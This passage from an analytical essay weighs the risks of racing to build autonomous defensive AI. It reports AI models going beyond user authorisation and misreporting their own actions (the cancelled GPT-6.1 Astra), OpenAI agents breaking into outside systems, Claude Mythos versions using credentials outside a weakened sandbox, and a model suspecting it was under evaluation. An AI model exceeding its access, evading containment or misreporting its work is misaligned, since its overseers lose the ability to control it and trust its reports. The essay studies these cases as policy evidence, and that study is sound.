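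OpenAI had reasons to stop besides fear of a disaster. Its models had attacked outsiders, and KSL reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Customers might leave and victims might sue. The government had also shown that it could take a model off the market. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, and the Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Regulators could also judge OpenAI's conduct against the account it had published in May of how its safety practices met new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

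Investors may also have mattered. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. A planned share offering gives a company a reason to look responsible, but also a reason to keep releasing impressive products.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

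During the second pause, news emerged that OpenAI had cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

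OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons that bear directly on autonomous defence. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, explains that OpenAI expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports Jain as saying that it was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users had authorised, and less reliable in reporting what it had done. A builder that needs a system to act alone would want that independence, but would also depend on the system to stay within its authorisation and report its actions accurately.

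This is the clearest case in the record of a company giving up a competitive advantage because of alignment tests. The model had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and the company could have released it with a warning. But the sacrifice was fairly small. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, that month, so it had new products to sell. It also had its reputation to consider after the summer's break-ins. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, only about a month after the cancelled model's planned release.

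OpenAI has since described further changes. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out controls for each stage from research to public release. These are the company's own descriptions of its rules, and how it acts in the next close product race will be a better test of them.

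### What staff asked for and what companies signed

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the think tank IFP, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that creating the option to slow down is a good response.

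IFP finds some empirical support for the claim about automation. It considers the other two plausible but hard to measure, and notes that the letter doesn't specifically justify any of them. The word "pace" could cover many policies. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, which is easier to support than slowing down now.

The letter is still useful evidence of how people inside the race see it. They asked a government for an international effort, which suggests they thought one company could achieve little alone. Their employers take a similar position. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute points out that every such offer depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms they can all verify. No company has offered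 to stop first. OpenAI says it will work on voluntary standards with other developers whether or not governments help, and wants international rules on when development should slow or stop.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

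- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They remain free to decide how fast to develop models, what to release and how much risk to accept. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. No Chinese company signed it.

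Such an agreement could still remove one source of pressure, because no signatory falls behind the others by paying for monitoring and audits if they all do. But the companies would still compete on speed, which is why Gan's model predicts that audits alone will not slow them down.

The accord arose as much from politics as from competition. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, so the companies needed to reassure the public. Trump opposes new safety regulation, and a voluntary accord let him show that the industry could police itself. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu. The day before the signing, Reuters described the draft prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to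 humanity". That warning gave Anthropic another reason to be seen signing a safety agreement.

### How far the record supports the models

The record supports the models' assumptions about motives more strongly than their predictions about conduct. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing its promise, and its remaining promises to delay depend on its lead and its rivals' caution. Other developers want to slow down only if everyone does. It is much harder to tell whether competition has made any developer less safe, because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without rivals. The best available comparison would be between periods when a company had a long lead and periods when it had a short one, but no one has published such a study.

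The difference between private and shared risks may help explain why the two companies acted so differently. OpenAI's escaped models damaged its own research systems and exposed it to angry victims and regulators, so OpenAI bore much of the loss from its carelessness. In the model by Han and colleagues, developers who carry their own risk become careful once it is high enough. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge concerned catastrophes that would harm everyone, where a company's own caution achieves least. A handful of decisions by two companies can't establish this pattern, and the companies may have acted differently because they have different leaders and views of the danger.

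Commercial rivalry is only a partial guide to how a state would behave if it built autonomous AI out of fear of another state. The state would lack much of what may have restrained OpenAI. A military project could conceal an escape from everyone but its own staff, who could not sign a public letter about it. No higher authority could order two great powers to suspend their systems, the way the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended. But a government does not have to impress investors or launch a product every few months, so it may find it easier to run more tests before using a finished system.

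The two kinds of rivalry are also becoming harder to separate. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but had reversed that position by 2026 and were seeking defence partnerships. A state that buys its defensive system from one of them gets a model developed under commercial pressure and may then add military pressure of its own. Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

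## Whether building makes the rival race

The defensive argument starts from the assumption that a rival will build autonomous AI whatever the builder does. But several leading AI companies say they would slow down if their competitors did, and governments may think similarly. If so, a builder that starts a programme out of fear of a rival may create part of the threat.

### Whether the rival's choice depends on the builder's

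The table gives both sides' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use and in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman prefer. The builder's payoff comes first.

| Game and builder's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: builder holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: builder races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Trust dilemma: builder holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
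| Trust dilemma: builder races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Building can provoke a rival to race in a trust dilemma, where mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria and the rival does whatever it expects the builder to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and the rival races whatever the builder does.

A state in a trust dilemma has to guess whether the other will hold back. If it puts that probability at t, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so holding back is better when t is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman rely on this when they argue that imperfect verification could be enough to support restraint.

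The low threshold depends on the assumed payoffs, in which a state that holds back alone is only one point worse off than a state in a mutual race. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 58 per cent. A government that greatly fears subjection would then need good evidence that the other side was holding back. A large new programme on that side would be evidence that it was not, so the programme could set off a race before it produced a working system.

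### How much danger turns one game into the other

Neither paper calculates how large the risk of losing control must be to change the game, but a small example can show it. Start with the prisoner's dilemma above and suppose that each state that races adds an expected loss of x to both countries, because its system might escape control. The builder's payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
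|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 3 | 0 − x |
| Builder races | 4 − x | 2 − 2x |

When x is below 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1 and 2 it is a trust dilemma, in which racing is better only if the rival races. Above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does. At x = 1.5, for instance, mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2.5, mutual racing −1 and holding back alone −1.5. If losing control would subtract 20 points, x is 1 when a racing state has a 5 per cent chance of losing control and 2 when the chance is 10 per cent.

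The upper limit disappears if a second racer adds no danger. A builder facing a reckless rival would then lose x whether or not it joined the race, and joining would still gain it 2 points. It would never have a reason to hold back alone, however dangerous the race became. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection to their own view. They answer that no opponent is certain to race regardless of what the other side does, and they take no position on what a state should do if one were.

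The lower limit depends on the assumption that a state racing alone is also in danger. If all the danger came from haste, a state without a competitor could take its time, and racing alone would still be worth 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma in three steps, and their numbers show how much this assumption matters.

| Stage of their argument | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
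|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case as advocates of racing see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision makes a mutual race worse, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The second gives racing alone and mutual restraint the same payoff. Only the third produces a trust dilemma, and it includes benefits from restraint that governments would still have to bring about, such as joint safety research and enforceable rules.

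Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would endanger the state that built it even without a close competitor, through an enemy attack, loss of control or a coup. They therefore assign a much lower payoff to a state that races alone than to one that joins in mutual restraint. A government that believes it could build safely without a rival close behind has no reason to accept those payoffs.

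### How a defensive programme could set off a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race, because racing can change both the opponent's incentives and how it perceives them. The opponent may come to believe that it has to race to avoid domination, and may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident about the effect on perceptions than the effect on incentives.

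The other reason is that a state that holds back can still try to stop its opponent, by offering cooperation or by deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence. Such threats could slow everyone down, but they could also lead to war, and a government might strike the wrong data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum firmly recommend cooperation, but because of these risks they are unsure whether to recommend deterrence.

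They warn that advocates of racing could bring about the race they predict. In July 2025, they saw three signs that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. These signs suggest that a race was avoidable then, but they do not show that American restraint would have kept China from starting one. A government may also hold back because it lacks chips or does not yet take the technology seriously.

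A builder can also speed up a rival by giving it something to copy, even if the rival's intentions don't change. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. If spies can steal its research, China can keep pace, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project. If they can't, China may resort to force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state.

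A rival can also copy a public model's capabilities without stealing the model, by training its own on the outputs. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT models, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies used the technique. If the agencies are right, American progress helps Chinese progress even if Beijing would have raced anyway. A builder could prevent this kind of copying by keeping its defensive system off the market, but spies could still steal the system.

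### When a pause is in each state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that a state is always better off racing, because it falls behind if it stops alone. Roussel and colleagues tested this claim in May 2026 with the model described earlier, in which each state either races or pauses. In the model, whether a state is better off pausing depends mostly on C, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of a safe victory.

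A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s))·(1 − e^(−B))·L − 1

If the rival races, pausing is still best if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s))·(e^B − 1)·L − 1

Here s is the safety of a racing state's system, which is 0.85. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. L is the chance that the other side wins when both make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the outcome. The constant e is the base of the natural logarithm.

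Applied to the rival, the two formulas give the range in which the builder's choice makes a difference.

| Situation | Rival races regardless | Rival does what the builder does | Rival pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| The same, but W = 0.7 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
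| The same as the first row, but the rival trails by 0.3 | C below 3.9 | C from 3.9 to 17.8 | C above 17.8 |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome for two equal states Preemption in the left-hand column, Trust in the middle column, and Safe Harmony in the right-hand column. Building provokes the rival only in the middle column. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes restraint easier, because a state gives up less by pausing.

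A long lead makes the rival less willing to pause. The gap of 0.3 in the last row is twice the advantage that a state gains by racing against one that pauses. At a C of 3, an equal rival would match the builder's pause, but a rival that far behind would keep racing, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The builder would still pause, since it would probably win anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. So the lead that Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner want would make it easier for the United States to be careful but harder to persuade China to do the same.

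All the thresholds are low for anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean extinction, which most people would consider far more than nine times as bad as victory is good. But each government acts on its own estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This is evidence about experts, the public and past diplomacy, but the model requires both governments to take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues see little concern about alignment in the current American administration.

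The model's pause is also weaker than a ban, because both states keep working towards superintelligence, only more slowly and safely, and one of them still wins. A state that trails by 0.3 has about a 5 per cent chance of winning if both pause, so it would accept almost certain defeat in return for safety.

This explains an apparent conflict between the two papers. The state that Katzke and Futerman describe, which considers subjection as bad as extinction, has a C of zero in the first row of the table and would race. Yet they conclude that it would prefer mutual restraint, because by restraint they mean that neither side builds superintelligence, so neither can subject the other. A government that fears its rival more than it fears accidents would gain little from an agreement to build safely but could gain a great deal from an agreement not to build.

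### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that, so far, only Washington appears to be spreading the story of a race to superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

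The American half of the claim is easy to confirm. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. ABC News reported that on 13 September 2026 President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". But the US government has not consistently acted on this view. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

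The best recent evidence of Beijing's position is its response to an essay by Dario Amodei. In the essay, dated 12 September, Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

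*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises criticism that *Global Times* also gathered from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, came closer to the point about beliefs when he said that once people describe AI as the technology that will settle national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

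These reactions show how a proposal to slow down can look like part of a race when it comes with measures to hold the other side back. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what Chinese cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to the computing power it needs. Chip controls may strengthen China's desire to build even as they reduce its ability to do so. The critics' reaction to Amodei's essay is evidence of distrust, but they did not announce a faster Chinese programme, so it is not evidence of a decision to race.

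Other Chinese statements stress risk and governance. According to ABC News, Xi Jinping has called for a global governance framework, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI security risks sooner. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue scheduled for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes a meeting without major breakthroughs. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions only AI and its risks and benefits. This difference in wording is only slight evidence for what Rendall and colleagues claim. *Trump rejects calls to work with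 China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump was turning down calls for closer cooperation within a week of the summit.

Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues cite a think tank's argument that a Western moratorium on superintelligence would only help China. The think tank's example was Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, who announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, shortly before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025. The example does not prove this, because the United States had not paused anything. But it does show that the ambition to build superintelligence is not purely American, even if the Chinese government has not adopted it.

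On the public record, the narrow claim holds up fairly well for governments and less well for companies. It is also weaker evidence about the threat than it may seem. A government that was secretly racing would still call for cooperation in public, and China could build something dangerous without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI before others, but a country could reach AGI through ordinary commercial development. Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures. Still, the record undermines any certainty that China would race whatever the United States did.

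### Why the rival may not return restraint

Restraint can fail even if only one government doubts the danger. Suppose the builder has the payoffs of the trust dilemma, but the rival considers the risk of losing control negligible and so has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The rival races whatever the builder does. The builder knows this and would get 0 from holding back and 1 from racing, so it races too, even though it understands the danger.

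This is a serious problem for the case for restraint, because both papers that conclude the rivals face a trust dilemma assume that leaders on both sides will come to see the risks. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer gave governments a more concrete example to consider, but a sceptic could reply that the company stopped its agents and fixed the problem.

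Even two worried governments may be unable to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They also expect it to be distinguishable from civilian AI, but this is doubtful, because companies train commercial models in the largest data centres too, and an observer who sees the building can't tell how far the developer means to go. Katzke and Futerman doubt that arms control could work for general-purpose AI as a whole, since its civilian and military uses look so alike. They also accept that spreading training over many sites, or finding more efficient algorithms, would make an agreement harder to monitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless the danger is very high, pacing lasts only if each side notices soon enough when the other speeds up.

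A rival that thinks it can win has less reason to hold back, particularly if it also trusts its own safety measures. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player, but acknowledge that politicians also compete at home and may put the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest. A leader who would get credit for victory and leave office before any disaster could prefer to race even if the country would not.

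The most practical objection to slowing down is that it shrinks the builder's lead. If the United States were eight months ahead and stopped for six while China carried on, its lead would shrink to two months. In the 2013 race model, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. A failed attempt at restraint could therefore leave the builder in a more dangerous race than the one it tried to avoid.

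Some of China's progress may depend on copying American models, in which case an American pause would eventually slow China too. But because the models to copy already exist, China could keep closing the gap at full speed and would slow only once it had caught up. Copying therefore makes it less likely that a pause would give China a long lead, but the United States would still lose its own.

A builder can limit these losses by holding back while it watches the rival and resuming if the rival races. This works if the builder would notice in time and could still catch up. Amodei doubts that it could catch up, since he thinks a late starter might never recover. If progress is slower or easier to copy, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may be, the builder loses much less by trying restraint first.

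### The break-even comparison with a rival that responds

The earlier comparison of the two dangers held the rival's chance of building fixed. To let it vary, write b0 for the chance that the rival builds if the builder holds back, and b1 for the chance that it builds if the builder goes ahead. Following Katzke and Futerman's example, assume that the rival's system would be a disaster for the builder unless a defence prevented it, and let f be the fraction of that threat that the defence leaves in place. Building is then the safer choice only if

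p·Lc + (1 − p)·b1·f·Lr < b0·Lr

Suppose the builder has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, losing control is as bad as subjection to the rival (a loss of Lr), and the defence removes three-quarters of the threat. If the rival has a 60 per cent chance of building whatever the builder does, holding back has an expected loss of 0.60 Lr. Building has an expected loss of (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.60 × 0.25) Lr, or 0.235 Lr, so it is clearly safer.

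Now suppose the rival is partly responding to the builder, and that its chance of building would be only 20 per cent if the builder held back. The expected loss from building is still 0.235 Lr, but the expected loss from holding back falls to 0.20 Lr. Holding back is now safer, even though the defence works as well as before, because much of the threat it counters would not have existed without it.

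If the builder goes ahead, the rival's chance of building is taken to be 60 per cent. The table shows how low that chance must fall for holding back to be safer.

| Share of the threat that the defence removes | Losing control as bad as subjection | Losing control twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 23.5% | 33.5% |
| Half | 37% | 47% |

A builder with a perfect defence should hold back only if doing so would almost eliminate the rival's programme. If the defence stops only half the threat and losing control is twice as bad as subjection, reducing the rival's chance from 60 to 47 per cent is enough to justify holding back.

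A rival's response could also make the builder's own system more dangerous. If the race became closer and the builder's chance of losing control rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the table's figure of 23.5 per cent would rise to 32 per cent. A smaller effect on the rival would then be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

Building could instead discourage the rival, which might give up if it saw no chance of catching up. Anthropic hopes that a long American lead will deter aggression. If building cut the rival's chance from 60 to 30 per cent, the expected loss from building would fall to about 0.17 Lr, and the defensive argument would be stronger than if the rival's chance stayed the same. But Katzke and Futerman expect a state that saw no chance of catching up to steal the technology or attack the project rather than give up.

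Nobody has measured b0 or b1 for the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that an opponent is "substantially less likely" to race if the builder refrains, but they give no figure, and the two governments have never tried mutual restraint on advanced AI. A builder that uses the same number for both is assuming that its own programme has no effect on its rival, which is hard to reconcile with its alarm about the rival's programme.

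## Whether alignment can succeed under time pressure

A builder can try to lower p, the chance that it loses control of its own AI, even if it doesn't know how its rival will respond. Supporters of the defensive argument can accept that haste makes AI less safe and still argue that a hurried builder could align its system well enough. For example, if the chance of subjection by the rival is 20 per cent without the defensive AI and 5 per cent with it, and losing control is twice as bad as subjection, building is safer when p is below 7.7 per cent. The builder might get p that low by using a lead over its rival to work on safety, by responding to customers who want reliable systems, or by having AI do the alignment research.

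### Spending a lead on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build a lead of about two years over China and spend perhaps six months of it on safety at the critical moment. He would also use the lead to bargain. Once China saw that it was going to lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules. He considers an earlier treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

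The plan needs a long lead. Anthropic's *2028* says only that American systems are at least several months ahead, and Aschenbrenner himself warned that poor security would let China steal the most important algorithms. To lengthen the lead without requiring American companies to build faster, IFP recommends measures such as tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights. However, Chinese commentators have already described chip controls as part of a race.

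*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When the alignment tax is substantial, a small discount on computing power for one developer can make a disaster more likely, because its performance grows faster than its safety. If the discount is so large that rivals can hardly compete, the developer no longer has to concentrate on performance, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. Helping a developer that is much more careful than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes the race more dangerous. A government that backs its own companies because they are slightly ahead, or slightly more careful, could therefore add to the danger.

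The leader must also be willing to use its lead for safety work. In *Superalignment*, another chapter of his 2024 series, Aschenbrenner complained that no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. OpenAI has since paused training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests companies have become more willing. But those decisions delayed it by only weeks, and Aschenbrenner's plan could require a government to give up half a year.

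To pause in time, a government would have to recognise the critical moment. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in less than a year. He imagines developers who catch a system misbehaving in a test and adjust its training until the measurements look good, without understanding why the adjustment worked. Meanwhile, China has just stolen the model and begun its own rapid development. The evidence would be so ambiguous that a frightened government could easily persuade itself that no pause was necessary.

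### Whether customers pay for alignment

Competition may reward alignment, because buyers want reliable systems. A customer whose email agent deletes messages without permission will look for a better agent, and an army wants weapons that obey orders. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

The model by Jensen and colleagues shows when this would work. It has two equations:

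s = A·R^α / f^θ

f = B·C^β

Here s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of safety. The developer's performance is f, and it uses computing power R for safety and C for performance. A, B, α and β describe how productive that computing power is. The alignment tax, θ, is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If α equals β and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for performance, it must multiply the computing power it uses for safety by 2^θ to keep the same odds of safety. That is four times as much if θ is 2, about 1.4 times as much if θ is 0.5, and no more than before if θ is zero.

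Jensen and colleagues expect the tax θ to be low, or even negative, where only safe products perform well by the market's standards. Self-driving cars are their example, since few people would buy a fast one that crashed. But they point out that the tax can return when a manufacturer decides how to use the technology. A car that drives itself on city streets as well as highways is more useful to its owner but harder to make equally safe. The builder of a defensive system faces a similar choice whenever it considers connecting the system to another network or weapon.

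The market rewards safety only if buyers can recognise it and benefit from it. This is mostly true of safety from everyday faults, which customers notice and are harmed by. Loss of control would be rare and might harm everyone, so each customer has little reason to pay extra to prevent it. An army may not discover a fault until it goes to war, as happened when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

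Outside inspection could help buyers judge what they are getting. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that this will work without government enforcement. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers paid them equally well, they would not be independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

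### Letting AI do the alignment research

A builder short of time may still have plenty of computing power. If AI can do alignment research, the builder could use that power to fit years of work into months. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on AI doing this research, because he doesn't expect people to align superintelligence by themselves.

Developers have long aligned models by training them to produce answers that people rate highly. Aschenbrenner expects this method to fail once people can no longer judge the work. If a system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater could not tell whether the code contained a hidden way in for attackers.

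He therefore wants researchers to first align systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, using several imperfect methods. AI assistants could point out suspicious lines of code for people to check. Researchers could train a system to be honest on problems that people understand and study whether it stays honest on harder ones. They could also look inside the system for signs that it was lying. If these methods worked, millions of copies of the system could research how to align its successors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also considers automated alignment research an especially important use of AI for safety.

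There is some evidence that AI can do alignment research. IFP describes an Anthropic project in which AI models and two human researchers proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. Over similar periods of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97 per cent and the humans by 23 per cent. The project covered only one problem and compared the models with only two people, but it suggests that a shortage of researchers need not hold alignment back for long.

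The plan also assumes that someone can check the results. Anthropic's project had a performance measure that showed which ideas worked, but there is no comparable test of whether a superintelligence will remain obedient after it gains access to an army. Aschenbrenner argues that checking is usually easier than creating, since a scientist may need months to write a paper that an expert can judge in a few hours. But he admits that fraud takes longer to find, and that a much weaker AI model could not reliably catch a stronger one misbehaving. The systems doing the research might also be misaligned and report their findings dishonestly.

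Automation speeds up capability research too. Aschenbrenner worries that alignment research will fall behind because its goals are harder to measure and because international competition will push developers towards capability. IFP warns that models become more likely to cause serious harm if they improve much faster than companies' methods for monitoring and controlling them. A thousandfold increase in alignment research would not be enough if the problems it had to solve grew faster.

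Aschenbrenner accepts that alignment will sometimes fail and proposes additional safeguards. Developers would keep the most capable systems on isolated computers, remove dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry from their training, and perhaps use as much computing power to monitor them as to run them. OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 used about a fifth as much. A military builder could keep its superintelligence in an isolated laboratory and deploy only the simpler weapons it designed. This would reduce the chance of losing control and the harm if that happened, but Aschenbrenner expects rivalry to force armies to deploy the superintelligent systems themselves fairly soon. He also thinks a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security.

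### What Anthropic's sandbox tests show

Anthropic's tests of successive models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, are the best recent evidence that developers can make progress quickly. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described in June, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

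This large improvement matters for the defensive argument because a builder would need to control the same behaviour, and Anthropic achieved it in about five months of intense competition. An autonomous defence that respects the limits of its access is much less dangerous than one that often ignores them.

But even a rate of 3.1 per cent may be too high for a system that acts thousands of times. If it faced 22 independent situations like those in the test, it would have about an even chance of breaking the rule at least once. One violation is much less serious than a loss of control, and the weakened sandbox offered more opportunities to break the rule than most ordinary work does, though an enemy would try to create such opportunities.

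Other kinds of behaviour did not all improve together. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version in between, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often obeyed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Anthropic found no openly malicious actions or long-term deception in ordinary monitored use.

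The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This was a different test from Anthropic's, and a model that considers this possibility does not necessarily behave differently. But if the model often suspects a test, researchers cannot easily tell whether it would behave as well when it believed its actions had real consequences. So the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is stronger evidence that developers can change behaviour in tests than that they have changed the model's underlying goals.

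### What it would mean to solve alignment

Plans to win a race safely often treat alignment as a problem that a team of experts can solve before the deadline, as the scientists of the Manhattan Project solved the problem of building an atomic bomb. Friederich and Dung criticise this comparison in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). They identify five assumptions behind it, and argue that each may be false:

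- alignment is binary, so a system either is aligned or is not
- it is a natural kind, a single real property that researchers can discover
- it is mainly a scientific and technical problem
- people can realistically achieve it
- researchers can turn it into clear, measurable criteria

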